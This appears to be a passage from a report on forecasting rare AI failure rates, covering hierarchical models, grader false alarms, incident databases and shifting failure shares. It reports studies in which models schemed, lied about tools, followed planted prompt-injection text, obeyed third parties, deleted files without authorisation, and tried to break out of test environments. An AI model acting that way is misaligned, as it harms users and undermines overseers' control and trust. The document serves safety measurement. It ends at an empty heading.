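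Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks, with success rates drawn uniformly from 0 to 100%, and ran each one 20 times. The average success rate was 48%, with a standard error (the typical error of an average) of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, which is too small by a factor of almost three. For tasks like these, the standard error formula gives 6.8 points with 20 runs per task and 6.5 points with unlimited runs. Running 400 different tasks once each would reduce it to 2.5 points.

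The understatement can be worse for rare failures, which may occur on only a few tasks. Suppose the developer's 20,000 runs were 100 runs on each of 200 tasks, and the model fails 20% of the time on one task in a hundred and never on the rest. The expected total is still 40 failures, or 200 in 100,000 runs. If the runs were independent, this total would have a relative error of 16%. With failures concentrated on so few tasks, the relative error is 72%, about the same as from 970 independent runs. A new set of 200 tasks would have a 13% chance of including none on which the model fails, and then no number of runs on those tasks would reveal a failure. When the developer split the total earlier, the deletion rate had a relative error of 48%. The less certain total would raise that to 90%.

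All this assumes that the tasks are a random sample of those the model will meet in use. If testers wrote 200 tasks about editing documents and none about freeing up storage, the model might never have a reason to delete anything. Ten times as many runs would measure the failure rate on those tasks more precisely, but that rate could still differ from the rate in use.

NIST, the US standards agency, makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in NIST AI 800-3, summarised in its *New Report* (2026). Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Testers can estimate benchmark accuracy as precisely as they like by adding more runs. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider confidence intervals because the test contains only some of the possible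 questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

In another example from NIST, models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, however, their results varied less between runs of the same question and more between questions. A tester with a fixed number of runs should therefore spread them over more questions for the table problems.

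### What hierarchical models have achieved

A hierarchical model estimates the rates of all the tasks together, along with how much they differ. In a simple version, the success rate p of each task follows

ln(p / (1 − p)) = family average + the task's deviation

The deviations come from a distribution whose spread the model also estimates from the data, which makes this a form of partial pooling.

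*HiBayES*, a 2025 paper by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, introduced software for fitting such models to AI evaluations. Testers there often have little data because a single agentic task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, and the software is meant to give stable estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The institute's summary, UK AISI's *HiBayES*, describes three trials. In one, which compared two models, the software found much the same differences as conventional tests but gave more detail about their uncertainty. In another, on a benchmark for agents, it handled tasks that models always or never solved, and the best-fitting version allowed for overdispersion.

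A 2026 follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares hierarchical models with simple confidence intervals and two kinds of bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Methods that ignored the levels in the data gave biased estimates and could show false differences between models. The cluster bootstrap accounts for the levels by resampling whole groups of related results, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On an agentic benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

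NIST reached a similar conclusion from tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks. Hierarchical models gave roughly the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averages, but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions about the data, some of which testers can check.

A trial with human participants shows how much pooling can change an estimate. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks, with or without help from language models. Only 4 of the 77 people with this help completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The researchers then fitted a hierarchical model with partial pooling over all five tasks, some of which many more people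 had completed, and the estimated ratio became 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Pooling narrowed the interval and moved the estimate from slight harm to slight benefit, although both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

These results concern averages and fairly common outcomes, not rates near 1 in 100,000. For example, *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses a hierarchical model to end a test once its estimates are precise enough. In nine trials, this saved 57–97% of about 2,000 planned runs and hardly changed the scores. The target was an interval less than 5 percentage points wide. For success rates below 1%, the software requires an interval one-fifth as wide, but that is still 1,000 in 100,000, or 500 times the deletion rate in the running example. A single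 failure in 2,000 runs would give an observed rate of 50 in 100,000.

### What makes failures related?

Failures may be related because they have the same cause or involve the same tools. They may also look related only because the same grader judged them or someone gave them the same label. Splitting a total by share depends on whether the failures' rates rise and fall by the same factor.

The best evidence for a broad family comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which scored 24 models on 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of human oversight. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.54. A single common factor accounted for 60% of the variation in scores.

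At a correlation of 0.54, one behaviour's score explains only about 29% of the variation in another's. The common factor was strongly correlated with general capability, at 0.72. It may also reflect developers training their models against many kinds of misbehaviour at once. Self-preservation was the one exception, with a slightly negative relation to the common factor. A developer interested in rare, severe failures would particularly want to know about such exceptions.

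Even a strong correlation would not make the shares constant. Suppose the rate of one failure falls from 100 to 50 in 100,000 between two models, and the rate of another falls from 10 to 1. The rates fall together, but the second failure's share of the total drops from 9% to 2%.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether an overall rate predicts its parts in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated tasks. They trained eight models on each of 13 datasets, giving 104 retrained models. For each one, they measured the increase in eight misbehaviours on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible rate). They also measured an overall rate of misaligned answers to eight standard questions.

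The overall rate predicted the average increase well, with a correlation of 0.84, but it was less good at predicting which behaviours had changed, leaving 40.5% of the variation in the models' profiles unexplained. Two retrained models with the same overall rate typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most, four times what the choice of test questions alone would produce. Models trained on insecure code had an average overall rate of zero, yet discrimination increased by 0.18.

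Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, the most dangerous category, increased the least. In the most affected model, it rose by 0.18, compared with an average of 0.57 across categories. A developer who assumed that every category rose by the same amount would have greatly overestimated the increase in this one. However, these models had deliberately harmful training, and the differences between ordinary releases may be smaller.

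*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a possible explanation for the different profiles. Strengthening different internal features of a model produced different sets of misbehaviours, and training on different bad datasets activated different features. The link between features and particular behaviours is only suggestive. If that link holds, two models can count as misaligned for different internal reasons, and the failure shares from one may not apply to the other.

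A feature of the situation can also cause failures across different tasks. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), models took more unsanctioned actions when the simulated environment included a goal conflict or a threat to the AI, consistent with earlier work in similar environments. Developers could therefore group tasks by whether they contain such a conflict instead of by the kind of harm that results.

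The figures from Williams and colleagues are slight evidence that shared tools matter. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, lying about tools and calculator hacking, which misuses the browser tool, each became 3.2 times as common, while false claims to be working in the background fell by about half. OpenAI counts all three as misalignment, but a family limited to tool use would have fitted the first two better. But two categories could easily agree by chance in a single comparison.

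Success rates on tasks that share tools do not always move in the same direction. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on 104 banking tasks, all in one scenario with the same tools. The average success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but the measured rate fell on 28 of the tasks. Some of those falls were probably due to chance, since only 46 of the changes in either direction were statistically significant.

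A shared grader can make failures look related when they are not. If an AI judge marks down long answers, for instance, a long-winded model will get worse scores for every behaviour. Petrova and Burden used one AI judge throughout. People who checked a sample mostly agreed with its scores (a correlation of 0.84) but agreed much less about which specific failures had occurred (0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). A judge like this could measure a family's total fairly well and still assign the failures to the wrong members.

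### Do rates in tests predict rates in use?

Developers need failure rates for ordinary use, and some tests predict these much better than others. Williams and colleagues compared their simulated deployment to OpenAI's standard test of difficult prompts. The simulation replays real conversations with a new model, while the standard test uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and the standard test did so in 7.

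Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts involved extremist content. None of the four models failed that part of the test, but their failure rates in ordinary use ranged from about 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies. In another category, non-violent wrongdoing, the failure rate on the difficult prompts fell from 7.7% to zero with GPT-5.4. A forecast based on the past relation between failure rates on the test and in use put GPT-5.4's rate in use at 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4.

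Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9% of runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Simulated deployments looked much more like real use, but they still have to be large enough to catch rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that one million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

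Outside testers rarely have access to recent conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting estimates were within a factor of 11 of the actual rates in 95% of cases, which is close enough to separate common failures from rare ones but not to set a precise rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely connected to agents, such as lying about tools. Unauthorized deletion is also an agentic failure, so public chats would probably predict its rate poorly.

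Sheahan and Carroll also used public chats to rank models from several companies by how often they misbehaved. For 11 models, they compared this ranking with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that looks for serious misbehaviour in simulated conversations. The two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Ordinary misbehaviour might therefore predict serious misbehaviour, but Sheahan and Carroll suggest, more cautiously, that common failures may largely determine Petri's overall scores too. If so, the agreement is not evidence about rare, serious failures.

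### When false alarms outnumber failures

Testing at this scale requires automated graders, and their mistakes matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose that the true failure rate is θ, that the grader catches a fraction r of the failures, and that it wrongly flags a fraction f of the harmless runs. The measured rate is then

rθ + f(1 − θ)

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to estimate how often people see content that breaks Pinterest's rules. If 0.1% of views are of such content and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of other views, about half of its flags are false.

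Deletions in the running example are fifty times rarer. The table assumes a true rate of 2 in 100,000 runs and a grader that catches 87% of deletions. The 87% and the false-positive rate in the first row come from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which GPT-5.4 judged whether reviewers of scientific papers had made the same criticism. Recognising a deletion should be easier, so the other rows assume fewer false positives.

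| False-positive rate | False flags per 100,000 runs | Real deletions flagged | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 3,200 | 1.7 | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1.7 | 1.7% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 1.7 | 64% |
| 0.0002% | 0.2 | 1.7 | 90% |

A grader can have a very low false-positive rate in ordinary use. The grader used by Williams and colleagues flagged extremist content in fewer than 1 in 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2. Its false-positive rate can't have been much higher than that, because the flagged replies include any false alarms. But some of the replies it flagged may have been harmless.

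If testers know how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also describes. It works well for common failures, but when failures are rare it is very sensitive to the false-positive rate, f. If f is 0.1%, the grader flags 101.7 runs in 100,000. A developer who thinks f is 0.09% will calculate a deletion rate of 13.5 in 100,000, almost seven times the true rate, and one who thinks it is 0.11% will get a negative rate. Measuring f with a standard error of 1 in 100,000, half the deletion rate, would take about ten million runs known to be harmless.

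The developer also can't safely reuse f from an earlier model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing it requires the grader to make mistakes at the same rates on both models. For example, a new model that asks about deleting files more often might trigger more false alarms without deleting anything.

False alarms also distort shares, and can make them look steadier than they are. Suppose one failure has a true rate of 100 in 100,000, deletion has a true rate of 2 in 100,000, and each has its own grader with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Even if the graders miss nothing, the measured rates are about 200 and 102 in 100,000. Deletion appears half as common as the other failure, when it is really a fiftieth as common. If the true deletion rate then fell tenfold, the measured rate would fall by less than 2%. A developer could conclude from years of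 such data that the share hardly changes.

The simplest remedy is to have people check every flag. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 20,000 runs would produce only about 20 false alarms. Software can sometimes do the checking, for instance by comparing files before and after each run. *ScopeBench* (2026) takes a similar approach with agents that exceed their permitted scope. It uses violations that software can verify as a lower bound, then adds those found by an AI judge. Because the judge flags too many runs, the paper also reports a corrected rate, but only as a check on the main results.

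Checking the flags doesn't find failures that the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in agents handling transactions. If a grader catches 20% of deletions and flags none in 20,000 runs, the 95% upper bound is 75 in 100,000, compared with 15 in 100,000 for a grader that catches every deletion. If nobody has measured what share of deletions the grader catches, the absence of flags gives no upper bound.

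## Can incident reports supply the totals and the shares?

Incident reports come from real use, so they include failures that testers never thought to look for. A forecaster could use them to estimate a family's total, a member's share, or both. For now, public databases can't reliably supply either, because they miss most failures and rarely record how much people used the system. Driverless cars are the main exception, because their crash reports are mandatory.

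### How two databases collect incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of news articles, court filings and social media posts, sent in mainly by volunteers. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to treat each article as a report and to group all reports of the same event into one incident. An event qualifies if it caused or nearly caused harm that probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A chatbot's wrong answer usually doesn't qualify if nobody relied on it, but a tester would count it as a failure. The AIID therefore covers only a small and unusually harmful subset of failures.

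The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automated alternative, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event. Language models then classify the event as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to harm) or neither. The monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and later articles about it are likely to appear as a separate event.

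In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 9,218 in the OECD monitor. They also searched both databases for US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 8 matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. Removing duplicates and articles about the problem in general left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

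The AIID has fewer duplicates, but its incidents vary widely in size. Of its 12 matches for 2025, six were individual cases, while two general reports together represented at least 10,000 conversations.

Counts can also change when no new incidents have occurred. The OECD switched to language models in November 2024 and has been reclassifying its older incidents. Atherton and McGregor warn that the number of incidents linked to a company in the AIID can change when editors merge two entries for that company.

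### Three things in one count

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, name three factors that an incident count mixes together. As a formula, the expected number of incidents in the database is

λ × E × q

where λ is the failure rate, E is the exposure and q is the chance that a failure ends up in the database. If the count doubles, AI systems may be failing twice as often, people may be using them twice as much, or journalists may be covering twice as many of the failures.

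For the self-harm conversations, Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimated the first two factors from OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, assuming that other chatbots were similar. By their estimate, US users had about 4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones, so the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%. Over the same period, the AIID's matches rose from 2 to 12, even though the failure rate fell. Fewer than one failure in 300,000 led to a match.

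A failure is unlikely to reach an incident database because it has to get through six steps. Someone must notice it, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and tell someone else. The people who run the database must then pick up the report and accept it as an incident. If half of the remaining failures get through each step, fewer than 2% reach the database.

Incident reports are most likely to cover dramatic failures, especially those that harm English speakers. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its sources probably undercount slow harms such as emotional dependence. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, says that databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

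Failures by AI agents may be especially hard for outsiders to see. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) gathers posts on the social network X in which users describe AI systems scheming, meaning covertly working against their users' wishes. Professional developers may be unable to post such cases because their employers' work is confidential. An agent that deletes a hobbyist's files may therefore be more likely to be publicly reported than one that deletes a company's.

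The chance that an incident gets reported also changes over time. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public attention to AI increases reporting, but individual incidents get less coverage as AI becomes routine. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, while others decline or come and go. A theme's share may fall because the failures have become rarer or because newspapers have lost interest in them.

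### How unequal reporting distorts a share

Suppose AI systems fail 10,000 times in real use, and 100 of these failures are unauthorized deletions. A deletion has a 10% chance of being recorded in the incident database, and any other failure has a 1% chance.

| | Failures | Share of failures | Expected reports | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 100 | 1% | 10 | 9.2% |
| All others | 9,900 | 99% | 99 | 90.8% |

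The developer in the running example knows from testing that the new model fails 200 times in 100,000 runs. Even if this total is exactly right, multiplying it by deletions' share of reports gives 18 deletions in 100,000 runs instead of 2. If companies kept all but 0.1% of deletions secret, deletions' expected share of reports would be 0.1%, and the estimate would be 0.2 in 100,000. For a small share, the error is roughly the ratio between the chance that a deletion is reported and the chance that another failure is, and collecting more reports doesn't reduce it.

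Unequal exposure has a similar effect. Most of the AI systems in a public database can't delete files, so deletions will make up a smaller share of the database's incidents than of the failures of an agent that has permission to delete files.

Epidemiologists sometimes compare two lists of cases to estimate how many are missing from both. If one database has 20 incidents of some class, another has 15, and 10 appear in both, the second contains half of the first's incidents. If it also contains half of all incidents, there were 30 in total. But this estimate assumes that the databases collect incidents independently. The AIID and the OECD monitor probably share many news sources, so they would tend to omit the same failures, and the estimate would be too low.

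### Driverless cars in the news and in official records

Abraham and colleagues had a rare chance to check the AIID against California's records. The state requires companies that test driverless cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and their mileage every year. The AIID had 75 driverless-car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and 57% of the months had none.

They compared the two monthly series from January 2019 to February 2025, a period they give as 85 months, although it is 74. The AIID had at most 4 incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.12. Allowing for a two-month lag in news coverage raised it only to 0.20, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

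Abraham and colleagues also divided the history of a harm into six phases:

1. no evidenced occurrence
2. rare occurrence
3. rapid expansion, unmitigated
4. endemic and unmitigated
5. endemic and mitigated
6. rare and mitigated

They used fixed rules to assign each month to a phase, once from the AIID and once from the state's records. The two assignments agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097), or 0.06.

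Low counts explain part of this. Suppose collisions averaged 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and the AIID recorded a random 6% of them. The correlation would still be only about 0.36, because the AIID would have zero or one incident in most months.

But the AIID's incidents were not a random sample of California's collisions. Some happened in other states, and some weren't collisions at all, such as a complaint about how Tesla described its driver-assistance software. Media attention also affected the AIID's counts. After the dragging accident in October 2023, Cruise suspended its driverless taxis, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Yet driverless-car incidents in the AIID became slightly more frequent over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to the press coverage.

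Mandatory reports are much more useful when combined with mileage. Mengesha and colleagues found that driverless-car crashes reported to US regulators nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the distance driven more than tripled, from about 57 million to 187 million miles. The rate therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 crashes per million miles. These rates are approximate because the 2025 mileage is partly an extrapolation and some crashes may have more than one report. But an error of a few tens of percent is small compared with the errors possible with news reports.

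### Can experts make up for poor counts?

Abraham and colleagues accept that their statistical methods could not recover the phases from the AIID, but argue that experts can still judge the phases by reading the reports. To try this, they assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that the number of incidents depends mostly on the miles driven. They then looked for reports that marked a fleet's arrival or departure, and picked out Waymo's first incident in 2016, an early Cruise crash in 2022 and the end of Cruise's service in 2023. Two of these dates matched important changes in the official collision data.

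This is weak evidence, since they knew the industry's history and already had the collision data. They also acknowledge that they had identified changes in the number of cars on the road, not in the risk per mile. A judgement about the phase may help a regulator decide what to investigate first, but it doesn't give a developer a rate, because "rare and mitigated" could describe one failure in a thousand runs or one in a million.

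### A deepfake total without a good denominator

No official record of deepfakes exists, so Abraham and colleagues had only the AIID's 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They measured exposure by counting the stars, or likes, that eight popular deepfake programs had received on GitHub, a code-sharing website. They halved the weight of each star every two years and also adjusted for the number of Google searches for "deepfake".

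The adjusted series jumped in March 2022 and stayed high, although the raw count didn't surge until 2023. The jump appeared with every setting tested, but its date varied by up to six months.

However, stars measure interest in a program, not how many deepfakes people make with it. From February to September 2025, the AIID had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest level in the series. Yet the adjusted risk was back near its long-term average, because the programs had gained so many stars. Abraham and colleagues could not tell whether the risk had really fallen. Mengesha and colleagues likewise concluded that public data on deepfake scams were too poor to classify the trend.

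Even the raw total was hard to forecast. Three methods predicted 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 deepfake incidents a month for the following year. If a forecaster split these totals by the same shares, the highest forecast for each kind of deepfake would be about six times the lowest, before counting any error in the shares.

### Putting incidents in the right class

Shares also depend on how accurately the incidents are sorted. OWASP, a software security organisation, publishes a list of the ten most important security risks in applications built on language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared the experts' ranking of 20 candidate risks with 6,639 reported incidents. Language models sorted the incidents into the 20 categories, and a human reviewer checked 1,200 of them.

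The classifier's precision, the fraction of incidents assigned to a category that belong there, was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads. It was only 13% for weaknesses in vector databases, which applications use to find relevant text for a model. Some incidents are hard even for people to classify. A deepfake video that spreads political lies could count as misinformation, as malicious use of AI or as an attack that uses video to get past safety filters.

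If precision and recall are known, a simple formula corrects the count:

true number ≈ labelled number × precision / recall

Recall is the fraction of a category's real incidents that the classifier finds. If the classifier assigns 100 incidents to a category with a precision of 13% and a recall of 50%, the estimated number of real incidents is 100 × 0.13 / 0.5 = 26. Lambros and Wilson used a Bayesian model that makes this kind of correction, treats precision and recall as uncertain, and allows for overdispersion.

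The estimates were very uncertain because many of the necessary checks were missing. One category had a single precision check, which left a 90% interval for its precision of 3% to 78%. The incidents came from databases of software vulnerabilities, except for 342 that came from a collection of AI harms in the news. Nobody had measured the classifier's precision on the news stories, or its recall on them for 16 of the 20 categories. For those 16, the model started from an assumed recall of about 1%. At that recall, each incident found represents about 100 real ones, so the assumption can affect the estimate more than the data does.

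Three categories, including data poisoning, came almost entirely from one of the two kinds of source, so Lambros and Wilson couldn't use the model to check these categories' rates against the other kind. For these three, they relied on the expert vote alone when combining the two rankings.

For the remaining 17, the experts' judgments agreed only weakly with the incidents, with a kappa of 0.20 and a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Experts ranked prompt injection first and misinformation thirteenth, but in the incidents they ranked twelfth and second. Both rankings could be right, because the experts were judging importance, not frequency. Prompt injection could be the most important risk and still cause few reported incidents if developers usually block it.

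The order of the categories by size was more reliable than their counts. On the checked incidents, it closely matched the order from the reviewer's labels, with a correlation of 0.92. But the classifier had assigned every incident to a category, including the roughly 38% that belonged in none. This inflated a few of the largest categories, an error that can leave the ranking unchanged but makes the shares wrong. The labels may be even less reliable for AI agents. In a separate set of 46 agent incidents, the classification reproduced only 26% of the existing labels.

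### What label errors do to a 1% share

Suppose a database holds 10,000 incidents. A classifier finds 80% of the unauthorized deletions and wrongly labels 2% of the other incidents as deletions. The table shows the results when the true share of deletions is 1%, and after it falls to 0.1%.

| | True share 1% | True share 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Real deletions labelled as deletions | 80 | 8 |
| Other incidents labelled as deletions | 198 | 200 |
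| Measured share | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Precision | 29% | 4% |

As with false alarms from automated graders, the measured share falls much less than the true share. A developer who knows that the precision is 29% can correct the first measurement to the true share, 1%. But precision depends on how common deletions are, so the developer has to measure it again when their share changes. Correcting the second measurement with the old 29% gives 0.75%, more than seven times the true share.

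### An attempt to forecast sparse security reports

Computer security has a similar problem with sightings, which are public signs that people are discussing or exploiting a software flaw. In *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2025) tried to forecast sightings of individual flaws, often from only 10 to 30 days of data with many zeros and sudden bursts.

They first tried an extended version of ARIMA that also used each flaw's severity. It sometimes predicted a negative number of sightings, and its intervals were too wide to be useful. Such models usually need 50 to 100 observations. Severity added little because it hardly changed from day to day. Poisson regression, which can't give negative forecasts, was more stable, especially with weekly totals. For flaws already past their peak, a simple exponential decay curve also worked better than ARIMA.

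Bonhomme and Dulaunoy illustrated these results with only three flaws and gave no overall error scores. In one example, they hid the most recent data and found that the Poisson forecast was too high. They note that ARIMA-type models can do well at forecasting vulnerabilities as a whole. Retailers also find totals easier to forecast than single products. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy did not try splitting a total among the flaws. Sightings also partly measure attention, so shares based on them would have the same bias as shares based on news reports.

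### What data would make an incident class usable?

First, an incident class needs a denominator that matches the failure, such as the number of sessions in which an agent had permission to delete files. Usually only developers and their business customers have these figures. *Scheming in the wild* likewise concludes that without developers' internal monitoring data, nobody can tell how far public posts understate the true rate.

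Reporting should also be mandatory above a fixed threshold, as it is for collisions in California, so that the count doesn't depend on what journalists find interesting. Voluntary disclosures by AI companies are a poor substitute because, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out, they partly reflect how much a company invests in detection.

Existing laws on AI incidents are narrow, according to Mengesha and colleagues. As of May 2026, the European Union's rules covered serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models, but did not require authorities to publish the reports. California's law covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control at a few leading developers. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly narrow, and neither state requires public disclosure. Even if these reports became public, they would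 contain only the most severe failures, so a forecaster could not use them to find what share of all failures is severe.

Finally, someone has to measure the accuracy of the labels, separately for each source and again whenever the mix of incidents changes. Measuring precision takes fairly little work. If about half of a category's labels are right, checking 100 of them estimates precision with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Recall is harder to measure when the class is rare. In the example with 100 deletions among 10,000 incidents, the classifier misses 20. A reviewer who read 500 of the incidents not labelled as deletions would expect to find only one of those 20.

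## Where do the shares become unstable, and would anyone notice?

Even a correctly measured share can go out of date. OpenAI's system cards for successive models cover many of the same categories of disallowed content. Williams and colleagues measured how often nine of these categories occurred in ordinary use of four models. The table gives the total rate and the shares of five categories.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
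|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine, per 100,000 replies | 195 | 233 | 225 | 274 |
| Sexual content | 36% | 23% | 39% | 40% |
| Harassment | 16% | 30% | 25% | 23% |
| Hate | 6% | 16% | 8% | 14% |
| Self-harm | 2.9% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Extremism | 0.05% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The total never changed by more than 22% from one model to the next, but the shares changed much more. Across all nine categories, a share typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.2 with each new model, or 1.7 excluding extremism. Some of this is chance, especially for extremism, which had very few cases under the earlier models.

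### When a fix removes one failure

Fixing one failure mode changes the shares of all the others. Suppose 100,000 runs produce 200 failures, of which 100 come from a single mode and 2 are deletions. If the developer eliminates the first mode, the total falls to 100 and the share of deletions doubles from 1% to 2%. A forecaster who applies the old 1% share to the new total predicts 1 deletion in 100,000 runs, half the true rate. If the developer fixes deletions instead, the total only falls to 198, so the forecast stays near 2 in 100,000 even though deletions no longer occur.

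From one model to the next, the rates of different failures can fall by very different factors. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic put several models through simulated hacking exercises that they couldn't complete within the rules. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outside system, in 82% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%. In a separate test of whether models try to break out of an isolated test environment, the rate fell from 59% to 0%. If both rates had fallen by the same factor, Mythos 5.1 would have tried to break out in 24% of runs. Anthropic suspects that the improvement came from removing training tasks that rewarded cheating, but hasn't confirmed this.

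It can also be hard to tell whether a fix has worked. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes a ledger of failures by AI coding agents, which records each fix and whether the same kind of failure happened again. A failure counts as not recurring only if at least seven days have passed since the fix. Seven days is a reasonable minimum for a daily problem, but a failure that happens once a month has a 79% chance of not recurring in that time even if the fix did nothing.

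### New models and new tools

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on 618 tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and so on. They then added four hazards to the same tasks:

- Someone other than the user asks for a change to the task, for example a friend who suggests a different password.
- Text planted in a record tells the agent to do something unrelated, which is a prompt injection.
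- A message asks for something that requires an app outside the task.
- An action such as a payment returns an error that doesn't reveal whether it went through.

With all four hazards present, the average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Lia and Dipta also measured the percentage of its earlier successes that a model lost to each hazard alone. The average loss was 42.2% for requests from other people, 21.8% for unclear errors, 19.3% for requests involving other apps and 9.7% for planted text.

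Stronger models lost more of their successes to other people's requests and to requests involving other apps, but fewer to unclear errors. Losses to planted text showed no clear trend. One reason losses changed with capability is that stronger models read more of what is around them. Another person's request reached the weakest model in 54% of runs and Claude Fable 5.1 in 96%. A stronger model can therefore be more exposed to a failure even on identical tasks.

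Two OpenAI models allow a test of fixed shares. The table gives the percentage of runs with each failure when all the hazards were present. The forecast takes GPT-6 Astra's actual total, 45.1 failures per 100 runs, and splits it by the shares of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. (One run can contain several failures.)

| Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Forecast for Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed someone other than the user | 53.6% | 18.9% | 16.3% |
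| Mishandled an unclear error | 48.9% | 12.9% | 14.8% |
| Tried to change an app outside the task | 35.0% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| Followed planted text | 11.1% | 1.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for the three common failures are within about 15% of the actual rates, but the forecast for the rarest is 3.4 times too high. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, since the forecast implies that Astra would follow planted text in 21 of its 618 runs, and it did so in about 6. The likely reason is that OpenAI had trained Astra specifically against prompt injection. In the company's own tests, the success rate of such attacks fell from 3.8% to 0.2%.

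A new tool can change the shares even if the model stays the same. Models lost 3.6% of their successes to planted text in emails and 24.3% to planted text in text messages. They lost about 46% to requests from other people in either place. If these were the only two hazards, planted text would account for 7% of the losses of an agent that reads only emails and 35% of the losses of one that reads only text messages. However, the emails and text messages contained different requests, so the type of message may not explain the whole difference.

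### When only the tasks change

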